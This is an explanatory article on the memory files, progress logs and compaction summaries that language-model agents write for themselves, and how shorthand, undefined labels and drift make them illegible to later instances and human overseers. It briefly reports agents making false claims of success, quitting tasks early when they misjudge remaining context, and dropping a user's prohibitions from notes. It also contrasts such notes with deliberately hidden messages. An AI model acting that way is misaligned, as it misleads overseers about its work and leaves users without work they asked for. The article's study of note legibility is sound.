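# Terse shorthand and drift in the notes that language-model agents write for themselves

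## What agents write down, and how a note loses its meaning

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a command that reads a file or runs a test. The program executes the request and returns the result, and the model continues towards its goal. Developers call this program the harness. It supplies the model's tools, prompts and files, and sets its limits. Coding agents write and repair software this way, and research agents carry out studies.

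An agent's task often involves more text than its model can take in at once, so the agent writes notes for itself, such as memory files, to-do lists and progress logs. These notes can shrink to a few words, contain names that no one can trace, or change gradually as the agent rewrites them. Another run of the model, or a person checking the work, then has to guess what the notes mean.

### Why an agent needs notes

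A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually pay by the token. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at one time. Harvard Agentic Science, a guide for researchers who work with Anthropic's model Claude, counts the user's messages, the model's replies, the contents of the files it reads and its intermediate reasoning toward this limit.

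*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) works through a small session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to fix a type error in `main.py`. The model requests the file, and the harness adds its contents to the history. The model identifies line 42 as the source of the error, requests an edit, and then requests a test run. The test output is so long that the history passes the threshold at which Codex shortens it. Shortening the history means losing the user's request, the decision about line 42, or the details of the failing test. The agent may never complete the repair if it loses the test details, and if it loses the decision, it may have no record of having made it.

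This shortening is called compaction. It replaces a long session history with a shorter version so that work can continue within the context window. Codex sends the whole history to the model with a fixed prompt that asks for a summary, and the summary takes the history's place. The harness can keep the full record on disk, but the model no longer receives it. According to Tirmazi and colleagues, deriving a fresh 100,000-token summary from a stored history of 800,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes of writing time for every query with Claude Fable 5, which has a 1,000,000-token window. Agents therefore carry the existing summary forward, and the next compaction starts from it.

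An agent loses more when a new session starts, because by default nothing carries over. Anthropic's engineers, quoted by VentureBeat, say that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant without notes that re-reads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

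### The kinds of notes

Products use the names loosely, and one file can do several jobs. In the table an instance means one running copy of the model.

| Note | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory file: facts, preferences and decisions for later use | The agent, in one session | The same agent or another instance, in a later session; any person who opens it | Until someone edits or deletes it |
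| To-do list: steps, each open or done | The agent, often from a person's specification | The current session, later sessions, a supervisor | As long as the work, or as long as its file |
| Progress log: what the agent has finished, what comes next, and why | The agent, at each stopping point | The next session, a supervisor | Usually the whole project |
| Scratchpad: working notes on the present task, in a file or a reserved part of the context | The agent, during the task | Mostly the same session | Usually the task |
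| Compaction summary: a short version of the session so far | The model, when the harness asks for it | The same session, after the cut | Until the next compaction absorbs it |

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory file in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People write the instructions in CLAUDE.md, while Claude writes the "auto memory" itself. Auto memory holds the user's role and preferences, corrections, project decisions, and pointers to outside information such as an issue tracker. An index called MEMORY.md has one line per memory, and the harness loads it at the start of every session, up to a size limit. Claude keeps the details in separate topic files and opens them when it needs them.

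According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can turn material from earlier sessions into local memory files in the background, so it doesn't have to write them as soon as the work stops.

Developers who build their own agents can give Claude a file directory, along with commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a standard prompt for this purpose, which tells the model to assume that its context may vanish at any moment, along with any progress not saved in the directory. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist of features before any real work. Every later session begins by reading both and ends by updating the log.

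People read these files too. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* is a first-hand account of a run that lasted about 25 hours, used some 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. The agent had instructions to keep Documentation.md current with the state of each milestone, the decisions and the reasons for them. The developer describes the file as "shared memory and audit log" and relied on it to follow the work after hours away from the screen, so the notes had to be clear to a person as well as to the agent.

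### Why the chain of thought is a separate case

The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers or acts. Du groups it with scratchpads and summaries as text that occupies the context window. This grouping is fair for describing storage but works poorly for studying meaning. Harnesses do not normally save the chain of thought for a later session. The same model reads it moments later, with the rest of the task still in view, so an abbreviation can be harmless there even if it would ruin a memory file.

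The separation also matters for the evidence, because much of the research on how training changes models' language looks at the chain of thought. That research concerns reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they lead to a higher score. Sometimes the score includes a length penalty, which lowers it as the model writes more tokens. Findings about reasoning text under such training are a reason to check memory files for similar changes, but they don't show that those changes occur there. A label that first appears in reasoning can pass into a memory file, since Anthropic's prompt for the memory directory asks the model to record its "status / progress / thoughts".

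### Shorthand, undefined references and drift

Complaints about agents' notes tend to run four different things together.

*Shorthand* is the use of abbreviations, dropped words, symbols and coined labels in place of full phrases. An *undefined reference* is a name, label or pronoun that a reader cannot work out from the note and the files it points to. *Content drift* is change in what notes assert, including loss of detail, as an agent rewrites them. Du calls this "summarization drift" when it happens in repeated summaries. *Wording drift* is change in vocabulary or grammar away from ordinary usage, whether or not the content changes. All four can affect *legibility*, which is how well a reader without the writer's context can recover what a text means.

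Any of them can occur without the others. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a guide for Codex users, coins the word "ExecPlan" for a certain kind of planning document and says that the term is arbitrary and did not appear in Codex's training data. This shorthand causes no trouble because the instruction file that uses it also gives the path of the file that defines it. It is just as easy to write an undefined reference without shorthand. "We should return to the approach that we discussed earlier" is a complete and grammatical sentence, but it is useless in a file on its own.

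Notes can drift in wording or in content. If a log moves over several weeks from "the test fails" to "test red" to "red", and the test did fail each time, only the wording has drifted. A summary can be in clear, plain English and still drift in content, for example by omitting the one exception to a rule.

### A constructed example

No real agent wrote the notes that follow; they are made up to show the mechanism. A coding agent is working on a program that uploads files to a server. Large uploads fail. During the session the agent lists three possible repairs, A, B and C, and tries B, which is to send each file in small pieces. It does not work yet, because the project uses an old version of a storage library. Before the session ends, the agent writes a note. In full sentences it might read:

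> Uploads larger than 100 MB fail in `src/upload/send.py` because the server closes the connection after 60 seconds. Commit `4e1c9a` made the program send each file in 5 MB pieces. The test `tests/test_large_upload.py` still failed because version 1 of the storage client cannot join the pieces, so commit `b27d03` reverted the change. Next, finish the upgrade to version 2 of the storage client on the branch `storage-v2`, then reapply commit `4e1c9a` and run the test. Do not raise the 60-second limit. The user ruled that out because other services share the server.

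The session that wrote this note could recover everything from it, but hardly needs it. A later instance, or a person who joins the project that day, can learn from it the cause, what was tried and why it failed, the next steps, and the one thing they must not do. They can also check most of this, because the note includes the exact names of the commits (saved changes to the code), the branch and the test.

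In clear shorthand:

> Uploads over 100 MB fail in `src/upload/send.py` because the server closes the connection after 60 seconds. I tried sending files in 5 MB pieces (commit `4e1c9a`, undone in `b27d03`), but `tests/test_large_upload.py` fails because version 1 of the storage client can't join the pieces. The next steps are to finish upgrading to version 2 of the client on branch `storage-v2`, re-apply `4e1c9a`, and rerun the test. Don't raise the 60-second limit, because the user said other services share the server.

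This version has about half as many words and loses almost nothing, because each clipped phrase has one sensible expansion and the exact names are kept. The original session and a later instance should recover the same facts from it as from the full sentences. A programmer should too, perhaps on a second reading, but a non-programmer would have trouble with "conn." and "v1".

Then there is this:

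> retry fix B after the v2 thing, see above

These nine words are clear to the instance that wrote them. "Fix B" is the second item in a list of three, "the v2 thing" is the upgrade of the storage client, and "above" refers to the test output. A later instance can tell only that some repair has to wait for something with a version 2. Even "retry" is unclear, since it might mean a second attempt at the repair or code that repeats a failed upload. If the instance searches the project, it may find the branch `storage-v2` and guess correctly. If there is also a directory called `api/v2`, it may guess wrong and spend the session on the wrong upgrade. "See above" doesn't help, because nothing relevant comes before it in the file. A person who followed the original session might remember what fix B was, but a colleague who didn't would know no more than the later instance does.

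The note also leaves out the user's ban on raising the 60-second limit, which a glossary for "fix B" and "the v2 thing" would not restore. Because raising the limit is the easiest repair, a later instance may well choose it.

Now compare a note that reads better than any of these:

> Uploads larger than 100 MB fail because the storage client is out of date. Upgrading the client to version 2 will solve the problem.

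This note has full sentences and no undefined references, but it is wrong. The server's time limit causes the failure, and the old client only blocked one possible fix. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), points out that a mistaken conclusion can survive compaction after the material behind it has left the context. I consider this at least as hazardous as the nine-word note.

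 A reader of "fix B" at least notices that something is missing.

### How the label loses its definition

The nine-word note is missing information, but the agent that wrote it could not have noticed this during the session. On every turn, the harness sends the model the history so far, so the label "fix B" arrives with the list that defines it. If the agent rereads its file during the session, the note seems clear because everything needed to understand it is still in the context. The note fails when the session ends and the next instance receives the file without that history.

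For a while, someone could still search the old transcript to find out what "fix B" meant. But Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period and keeps the memory files, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also records in many of these files when they were last changed, so a reader can learn the label's age but not its meaning.

The project itself can sometimes supply a note's missing meaning, as the branch name did in the example. This is less likely with auto memory, because Claude is supposed to leave out whatever it can derive from the code, which is a sensible way to avoid clutter. The notes therefore hold mainly what the code cannot restore, such as a user's decision or a deadline, and if a label in them is undefined, its meaning isn't recorded anywhere else.

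A definition can also disappear during a session. Compaction may drop it, and so may tool-result clearing, which Anthropic describes as removing old tool outputs that the agent could fetch again and keeping only the record of the call. If "above" in a note referred to a test's output, after clearing it refers only to the record that the test ran.

Tirmazi and colleagues have a mathematical model of compaction that defines the reader's position precisely. Alice holds the whole history and sends Bob a single message of at most *B* bits before she knows what question he will get. Bob then receives the question and must answer it without asking Alice anything. The researchers prove that the smallest *B* at which any summarizing method can keep its expected error to ε equals the problem's one-way communication complexity at that error, which is the length of the shortest message that would let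 any Alice and Bob achieve it.

The theorem covers a single compaction, but the writer and reader of a memory file are in much the same position, though the reader can usually consult the project's files as well. The model also assumes that Alice and Bob agree beforehand on how to encode and decode, so even a very short code can be perfectly clear to Bob. An agent and its successor have no such agreement. They share ordinary language, programming conventions and the project's files, which are enough to understand "storage client v2" but not "Fix B", which belongs to a code used only in the finished session.

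In its template for plans, OpenAI likewise tells the agent to write for a reader who has only the project's current files and the plan, and who "cannot infer what you meant from earlier milestones". It forbids the phrase "as defined previously" and requires a plain definition of every technical term, even if that means repeating something.

The intended reader of "fix B" loses its meaning along with the overseer, and this can happen without anyone wanting to conceal anything. These notes therefore differ from deliberately hidden messages, in which a writer chooses words so that the intended reader recovers a meaning that an overseer misses.

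## What developers and users report about agents' notes

People who run agents report much the same faults as those in the invented upload notes. But most of these reports concern messages to users, code comments and briefings to other agents, and only a few concern files that an agent wrote for its own later use.

The fullest account is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a document that describes how the company tested the model and how the model behaved. Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public, and outsiders would have few conversations of their own to judge it by, so the company added a section of impressions from staff in various roles. Anthropic calls these impressions illustrative and warns that they may not hold in other settings.

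### Writing for a reader who already knows

By default, Mythos Preview wrote densely and technically, using shorthand and referring to things as if the user already knew and remembered them. Some staff found this quick to read and compared it to working with a very able colleague, while others had trouble understanding it. How closely each reader had been following the work might explain the disagreement, but Anthropic doesn't report this.

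The company gathered this material by giving the model access to internal Slack discussions about itself and asking it to describe its own habits. One instance wrote: "I'm modelling a reader who already knows what I know, and that's frequently nobody." It added that it could usually fix the problem when someone pointed it out, but that the default kept coming back. Another instance described the model as a sharp collaborator with, among other things, a "compression habit".

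These explanations deserve less weight than the complaints they try to explain. Different instances gave consistent answers, but they all had access to the same staff discussions and may have been repeating them. Anthropic also cautions that the model tends to produce overly neat explanations. The diagnosis is plausible, and it fits the "fix B" example, which seemed clear to the instance that wrote it, but Anthropic reports no test of it.

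The observations from software work are more directly about notes. They come from internal use of the model as a coding agent, with some evaluation by outside parties. Mythos Preview left notes in code and in pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before they enter a project), and these notes tended to mention details that a reader wouldn't have. Like a memory file, they outlast the session, and a later reader may have little context besides the code. Anthropic gives no count of the notes and quotes none. It says that prompting could steer the style, but not by how much.

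The model did best on long, unsupervised tasks. Early testers let it run alone for many hours, while some people who worked with it turn by turn found it slow and less useful. So the users who benefited most had probably seen the least of the context needed to understand its notes. Several engineers said their own ability to check the work was now the bottleneck, and the model's writing style made checking harder.

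None of this means that the notes were false. In the outside evaluation, Mythos Preview made false claims of success and failed to verify its work significantly less often than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did on the same tasks. One complaint did concern content. When people asked Mythos Preview to write up a past incident, it usually settled on a single root cause and didn't consider that several factors might have contributed. Such a write-up can be in good English and still point the next reader to the wrong fault, like the invented note that blamed the storage client.

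### Reports from later models

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide to a later model, describes a similar problem in long sessions with many tool calls. The text shown to the user can be full of implementation detail, steps joined by arrows, and references to thinking the user never saw. Fable 5 returns only a summary of its reasoning, so if it coins a label while reasoning, the user may not find the definition anywhere.

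The guide offers a prompt to deal with this, which lets the model write tersely between tool calls but requires a final summary that suits a reader who saw none of the work. In the summary, the model must spell out terms, drop labels it made up while working, and give each file or commit it mentions its own clause in plain language. Elsewhere, Anthropic recommends telling the model to keep its output short by leaving out details that wouldn't affect what the reader does next, rather than by reducing sentences to fragments and abbreviations.

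The company would hardly have banned "hyphen-stacked compounds" unless Fable 5 had been producing them, but the prompt doesn't record actual cases, and it is hard to tell how often they occurred. Anthropic says the guide covers the behaviors that most often need adjusting. The guide describes two other problems, stopping early and worrying about the context budget, as rare, but doesn't describe hard-to-follow reports that way. This is thin evidence that the fault is fairly common.

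The prompt also doesn't make clear whether memory files may contain shorthand. It allows shorthand in the text between tool calls and forbids it in the final summary. An agent writes a memory file through a tool call in the middle of its work, but whoever reads the file later won't have seen that work. A model that followed the prompt literally could treat the file as working text and fill it with shorthand. Anthropic doesn't report that this happens, but its separate advice on memory files has no rule about abbreviations or invented labels.

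Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes the next version as using little unexplained jargon but sometimes writing denser prose than Fable 5, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks. Fable 5.1 also gives users fewer updates during long runs, and its final message may cover only the last step, so the message could leave out most of what happened even if it contained no shorthand. The guide also includes a prompt against "mannered prose", such as calling a parameter worth varying "a dial worth turning".

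Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 communicates more clearly than its predecessors, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*, a Romanian news report. There is little to check this claim against. The report gives a figure for speed, 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1, but none for clarity. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists final reports among the subjects on which Fable 5.2 differs from earlier models, but the difference could be better reports or just different problems.

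Users have complained about the wording as well. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, a user draws on their own conversations with Fable to argue that Claude habitually describes abstract relationships as characters acting on each other, a style the user calls "Claudish". Another complaint on the same page is that asking for a less technical explanation doesn't help, because the technical level isn't the problem. That agrees with the description of Fable 5.1, whose prose could be hard to read even without much jargon. But one user picked these examples, and they come from conversations, so they aren't evidence about what the model writes in a file for itself or about the odd words that researchers have found in models' reasoning text.

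### Details missing from agents' own notes

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) is the most direct report on notes that a model wrote for itself. Cognition adapted Devin, its coding agent, to Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Without any prompting, the model wrote files such as SUMMARY.md and CHANGELOG.md, both for the user and for its own later reference, and it did this more as it approached the end of its context window.

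Cognition thought it might be able to replace some of its own memory management with the notes the model wrote to files, but the notes weren't complete enough. Sometimes the model paraphrased its task and left out important details. Devin, the company's coding agent, performed worse and had gaps in specific knowledge when it relied on the notes without Cognition's compaction and summarization systems. The developers said "the model didn't know what it didn't know". Alice has the same difficulty in the mathematical model of compaction.

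This comes closer to an experiment than anything else in the field reports, because the developers compared the notes with an alternative. They don't say how many runs they compared or how far performance fell. They removed Devin's other memory systems at the same time, so part of the drop may come from losing those systems rather than from the quality of the notes. The 12 percent gain that Cognition published, from its own tests, is for the rebuilt Devin as a whole. Cognition has an interest in its own technology, but it had been looking for a reason to remove some of it. It also thought that better prompting would very likely improve the notes. Anthropic now lists Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated.

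Cognition's post is decent evidence of content loss in an agent's notes, but not of terse shorthand. The problem was what the agent chose to keep, and nothing in the post suggests that the notes were too short. In some cases the agent spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, and it tended to write more summary text when the context window was shorter.

Part of the problem may be that agents write handover notes too early, with work still to do, because they misjudge how much context they have left. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it judged that its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained. Cognition worked around this by enabling a million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model behaved normally. In very long sessions,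 Fable 5 occasionally offers to summarize and hand off the work, or cuts its own work short. Anthropic says this happens mostly when the harness shows the model a countdown of remaining tokens.

Compaction summaries lose details too. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 has a section for developers whose own software asks for the summary and who find that it drops constraints, decisions or exact details. The recommended instruction names what the model must keep:

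- problems that came up, and how the agent handled them;
- options that someone raised, tried or set aside, and why;
- requests, decisions and prohibitions, in exact terms;
- where the work stands now;
- anything still open or promised;
- names, numbers, links and wording that would be hard to reconstruct.

The model must cover these points completely, even if that makes the summary longer. It should stay close to the user's own words, but may reduce its own reasoning to conclusions if nothing on the list is lost. I expect this instruction to preserve the ban on raising the 60-second limit in the upload example. The instruction protects the reasons for rejecting options better than the reasons for accepting a diagnosis, so a later instance could still inherit "the storage client is out of date" without any record of how the agent reached that conclusion. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 responds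 well to the instruction but publishes no error rates with and without it.

### What goes into a memory file

Developers' advice on memory files shows what they think a later session needs, not necessarily what agents write. Anthropic's guide for Fable 5 recommends one lesson per file, with a one-line summary at the top. The agent should record both corrections and approaches that worked, and say why they mattered. It should update an existing note instead of duplicating it, and delete notes that prove wrong. The guide says the model performs particularly well when it can record lessons from earlier runs and refer back to them, but gives no figures.

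The request for reasons is sensible, because a rule such as "don't raise the limit" is easier to apply and to retire if the reader knows that other services share the server. The advice not to save anything that the chat history already records is riskier, and it goes further than auto memory's similar rule about code. A developer who follows it would need to check that the history will last as long as the notes, since Claude Code's transcripts don't.

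Anthropic's general guide recommends a structured format such as JSON for test results and free text for progress notes, and it gives a sample of each. The sample progress file is an illustration, not a real agent's note, but it shows what the company considers good enough. One line tells the next session to investigate failures in "test #2". This shorthand works because the accompanying JSON file gives test 2 a name and a status. The progress file also warns against removing tests and gives a reason. A weaker line records that the agent changed the user model "to handle edge cases" without specifying which cases, so a later instance would have to work them out from the code.

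A short post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) includes a real memory file. On July 3, he told Claude Code in one sentence to use its judgment in choosing a less powerful model for coding tasks, and to run that model in a subagent, a separate instance that does part of the work. In response, Claude saved the memory file, which could affect later sessions.

Willison was following a tip on how to make his Fable tokens last in the few days before a price rise, but the instruction he typed mentions neither prices nor dates. Unless Claude learned the reason elsewhere in the session, it couldn't have recorded it, and a later session might keep choosing cheaper models long after Willison had stopped caring about the cost. When a note lacks a reason, the user may never have given one, in which case better writing by the agent wouldn't supply it.

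### Fragments from a run with several agents

Briefings to subagents are the best available substitute for evidence about memory files, because the reader starts without the writer's context, though the writer is usually still running and could answer questions if the harness allows it. Some staff who watched Mythos Preview hand out tasks thought it "disrespectful". It could be curt, and it sometimes explained trivial things at length while leaving out context that the subagent needed. Anthropic suggests that curt commands may be efficient in this setting. That may be right about the tone, but it doesn't justify leaving out needed context.

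Anthropic later described Fable 5 as much more dependable than Claude Opus 4.8 at starting and managing subagents. That comparison doesn't show that briefings had improved since Mythos Preview.

Anthropic quotes some of the wording from one episode, in which Mythos Preview was debugging a faulty harness that ran several agents. When someone prompted it to reflect on how it had been treating the subagents, it picked out some of its own phrases, including "researcher-1 died", "might die the same way", "don't over-batch", and, from a prompt to researcher-5, "speed matters — you might die".

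None of these is an ordinary abbreviation, although the last one omits the words that would connect speed with dying. "Researcher-1" is a coined label that only someone with the list of subagents can understand. "Died" presumably means that the subagent stopped working, but it could refer to a crash, a time limit or a deliberate shutdown, which require different precautions. "The same way" refers to how an earlier subagent failed, which a new subagent may not know. "Don't over-batch" gives no reason for the rule, and if "batch" means sending many requests at once, the reader has to guess how many would be too many.

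These phrases are weak evidence about the briefings because they are short excerpts, and the surrounding text may have explained them fully. The model also selected them for their emotional tone, not because anyone had misunderstood them, and it described them as off in tone but accurate.

Written traces can also help agents. An Anthropic team in London once had to set up a model in a production environment whose constraints the team didn't know. Mythos Preview worked through the errors one at a time by looking at other environments, reading documentation and following clues in earlier commits. Anthropic doesn't say who left the clues or how they were worded. Mythos Preview could check them against live systems and documentation, which an agent reading an isolated memory file can't always do.

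### How many cases there are

Counts are the weakest part of all these reports.

| Observer | Model and setting | Text observed | Cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, internal use | Messages, notes in code and pull requests, briefings to subagents | No total; a few phrases from one debugging episode |
| Cognition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin | Summary files that the model wrote unprompted | No total; a comparison with Devin's own memory systems, without figures |
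| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, long agent sessions | Reports to users | No total |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, long agent sessions and compaction | Reports to users, compaction summaries | No total |
| *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors* | Fable, one user's conversations | Replies to the user | Some examples of the writer's choosing |
| Willison | Claude Code | A memory file | One |

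Even an accurate report of confusing notes is hard to interpret without knowing how many notes the agent wrote. If Mythos Preview left ten thousand notes in code and fifty confused somebody, the people working with it would remember the fifty. Prompting guides have a similar bias because they are meant to list behavior that needs correcting. Some people found the dense style quick to read, but a reader who understands a note rarely writes to the developer about it.

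Almost all of the observations also concern Claude. The only exception is a passing remark on the LessWrong page that ChatGPT sometimes speaks oddly. Cognition is an outside company and Willison an independent user, but neither compared Claude's notes with those of another developer's model. The habits could therefore be common to agents in general or result from the way Anthropic trains its models.

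None of these observers counted shorthand in memory files or followed the same file from one session to the next. Anthropic's descriptions of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 compare the two models only on the prose that users read. These reports contain no data on whether a single agent's notes become terser as it keeps rewriting them.

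## How length limits shorten notes, and whether abbreviation saves tokens

Claude Code and Codex both limit how much stored text reaches the model when a session starts. An agent whose notes have outgrown such a limit can leave facts out, move them to another file, or abbreviate them. In the upload example, it could drop the user's ban on raising the 60-second limit, move the ban to `uploads.md` and keep a pointer to it, or write "no 60s bump". Only abbreviation produces shorthand, and it often saves less than it seems to because models read tokens, not letters.

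### Limits in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic limits MEMORY.md, the index of Claude Code's automatic memory, to 200 lines or 25KB, whichever comes first. Claude sees anything past the limit only if it opens the file. The CLAUDE.md files that people write have no such cutoff, but Anthropic recommends keeping each one under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

Codex reads instruction files named AGENTS.md before it starts work, and a project can have one in each directory. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins them in order, from the project's top directory down to the one it is working in. By default, it stops adding files when their total size reaches 32 KiB. People write most of this text, but some of it may come from the agent. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* suggests asking Codex for a retrospective when it repeats a mistake, and then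 updating AGENTS.md.

| File | Limit | Text beyond the limit | The maker's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md (Claude Code) | First 200 lines or 25KB | Stays on disk but doesn't load at the start | Keep details in topic files |
| CLAUDE.md (Claude Code) | No cutoff; target of under 200 lines | Loads, but Claude follows the file less reliably | Trim it, or use rules that load only for matching files |
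| AGENTS.md (Codex) | 32 KiB for the combined files, by default | Doesn't reach the model | Raise the limit, or split the file across directories |

The order of the text determines what gets cut. Codex adds the files for the most specific directories last, so a long general file at the top can leave no room for the rules for the code the agent is about to change. Vaughan (2026), in *AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns*, cites a bug report about Codex ignoring instructions near the end of a file larger than 32 KB, with no warning on screen. A post on DEV Community points out that the last lines of MEMORY.md are often the newest notes. Mintlify, a documentation site, says that Claude Code gives a warning when it cuts the index, while the blog skeptiklog (2026) says that the lines disappear silently. They may describe different versions.

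### What the prompts ask for

According to a third-party copy of Claude Code's memory prompt on Docs.rs, a software documentation site, the model should give each memory one line in the index, under about 150 characters, with a link to the topic file and a short "hook". It must never write the memory itself into the index. Anthropic's current wording may differ. The limits also don't quite fit together, since at 150 characters a line the index would reach 25KB after roughly 165 lines, before the limit of 200.

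This limit is tight for the pointer, but the fact can take up as much room as it needs in the topic file. The pointer may become too vague. If it reads only "upload fix, v2", a later instance may not realize that the file contains a user's prohibition, and may never open it.

Claude Code also has a background process that tidies its memories. According to skeptiklog, it starts after 24 hours and at least five sessions, deletes stale entries and facts that later sessions contradicted, and keeps the index under 200 lines. It also replaces relative dates with absolute ones. Changing "Friday" to "October 9, 2026" makes a note longer, but the note still makes sense a month later.

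Codex has a similar process for the memory files it writes in the background. *Memory Writing Agent*, a user's published copy of the prompt, instructs the model to prefer compact summaries, exact error messages and pointers over long copies of tool output. But under its "wording-preservation rule", the model should keep short, searchable phrases from the source instead of paraphrasing them. The prompt gives "the user prefers evidence-backed debugging" as a bad example. The better version is several times as long and quotes the user's demand that the agent check a particular Cloudflare rule and keep going until it found the answer. The prompt sets no target for the number of entries.

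The same prompt does encourage one kind of shorthand: its templates use arrows, as in "symptom -> cause -> fix". Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 discourages this style in reports to users. In a memory file with labelled sections, the arrows have a fixed meaning and probably do little harm.

In February 2026, OpenAI developer zuxin-oai tightened the memory prompt in *codex-rs* because the model was covering too little of its source material, which the developer described as "laziness". The changes included extra checks for completeness. The problem was missing facts, and the developer didn't mention abbreviations.

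Compaction prompts call for brevity in general terms. *Context Compaction Research* (badlogic, 2025) collects the prompts of several coding agents. Codex's prompt tells the model to "be concise, structured, and focused" on helping the next model continue. The prompt for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, calls for a summary that is "detailed but concise", and the Claude Code prompt, which users extracted, calls for a "detailed summary". None of the three sets a maximum length or tells the model to abbreviate or write in fragments. Codex also keeps up to about 20,000 tokens of recent user messages beside the summary, so a recent prohibition from the user survives in its original words.

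*Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex uses its readable prompt only when it compacts on the user's own machine. With models that OpenAI hosts, compaction happens on OpenAI's servers, and Codex ignores any prompt the user has set. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the result as an encrypted item that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Outside researchers therefore can't check whether these summaries contain shorthand, or even whether they are ordinary text.

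An explicit instruction to be brief can have more effect than a size limit. Until recently, Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every session, told the model to write no code comments by default, to keep any it did write to "one short line max", and not to create planning or decision documents unless the user asked for them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes these lines as examples of rules that were sometimes wrong, since complex code can need longer comments. The company has removed more than 80 percent of the prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The new prompt tells Claude to match the comments in the surrounding code. If Anthropic's staff ran Mythos Preview with the old instructions, they could partly explain its cryptic notes in code,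 but the company doesn't discuss this.

### Mastra's observational memory

Mastra is an open-source framework for building agents, and it counts its limits in tokens. Its "observational memory" replaces old messages with notes while a conversation is still going on. The Decoder's *Mastra's open source AI memory uses traffic light emojis* and Mastra's *Observational Memory* describe the process:

1. Messages accumulate until they reach 30,000 tokens.
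2. A background agent, the Observer, turns them into short dated notes, which replace the messages.
3. The Observer marks each note with a colored circle: red for important information, yellow for details that may be relevant, and green for background.
4. When the notes themselves pass 40,000 tokens, another agent, the Reflector, rewrites the whole log. It merges related notes and condenses older ones more than recent ones.
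5. The rewritten log takes the place of the old one, and new notes follow it.

Developers can change both thresholds. They can also share the notes between a user's separate conversations, which makes the log work much like a memory file.

Mastra says that the Observer shrinks ordinary conversation by a factor of 3 to 6, and sessions with many tool calls by a factor of 5 to 40. The company's launch post on Product Hunt, *Observational Memory by Mastra*, claims 6 to 40. These are the vendor's own figures. In its best example, a web page of 50,000 tokens shrinks to a few hundred. That is a factor of more than 100, which is outside these ranges, so they presumably describe whole sessions and not single pages.

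If the claims are right, compressing by a factor of 6 turns each batch of 30,000 tokens into 5,000 tokens of notes, so the log reaches 40,000 tokens after eight batches, or 240,000 tokens of conversation. At a factor of 3, it reaches that size after only 120,000. From then on, the log stays around 40,000 tokens however long the conversation runs, so the Reflector must keep condensing or dropping older material to make room.

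According to Mastra's documentation, the Reflector condenses older notes, which is a form of summarizing. The Decoder reports that it only restructures the log and doesn't summarize it, but the documentation is a better guide here. Experiments on repeated rewriting can test whether accuracy suffers when a model does this many times.

The sample notes in The Decoder's article are easy to read. They leave out an occasional "the" and shorten "authentication" to "auth", but otherwise use full words. One deadline is written as "due in 1 week (meaning January 22nd 2026)", which uses extra tokens so that a later reader won't have to work out the date. Most of the token saving seems to come from the Observer leaving out greetings, the bulk of each web page, and similar content.

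Mastra also reports a score of 94.87 percent on LongMemEval, a test of memory in long conversations, using OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The score measures whether a model can answer questions from the notes, not whether a person could.

### Why a shorter spelling may save nothing

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. Its developers build the vocabulary from a large body of text, and common sequences usually get their own entries. A frequent word such as "function" can therefore be a single token, in which case shortening it to "fn" saves six letters but no tokens. If an abbreviation has no entry, the tokenizer splits it into pieces, and the abbreviation uses more tokens than the single-token word it replaces.

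The example below is made up. It assumes a tokenizer whose vocabulary includes each ordinary word, "bc", "conn" and the comma as single tokens, but not "lrg", "uplds" or "srvr", which take two tokens each.

| Version | Characters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Large uploads fail because the server closes the connection | 59 | 9 |
| Lrg uplds fail bc the srvr closes the conn | 42 | 12 |
| Large uploads fail, server closes connection | 44 | 7 |

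The respelled version has 29 percent fewer characters but uses a third more tokens. Dropping words does save tokens, but one of the dropped words is "because", so the reader has to infer that one event caused the other. Real tokenizers differ in which short forms they have entries for, so developers have to count tokens to find out whether an abbreviation saves any.

Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, repeats a stronger claim by the programmer Haupt that Rust's `fn` is less token-efficient than `function`. Ustynov gives no token counts for either.

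Claude Code limits notes by lines and bytes, and Codex limits them by bytes. Neither counts tokens, so an agent that abbreviates its words can fit more entries under 25KB even if the model then has to read more tokens. A limit on lines doesn't discourage long lines. Mastra's thresholds are in tokens, so abbreviations that take more tokens than the full words would fill the log sooner.

### The log experiment

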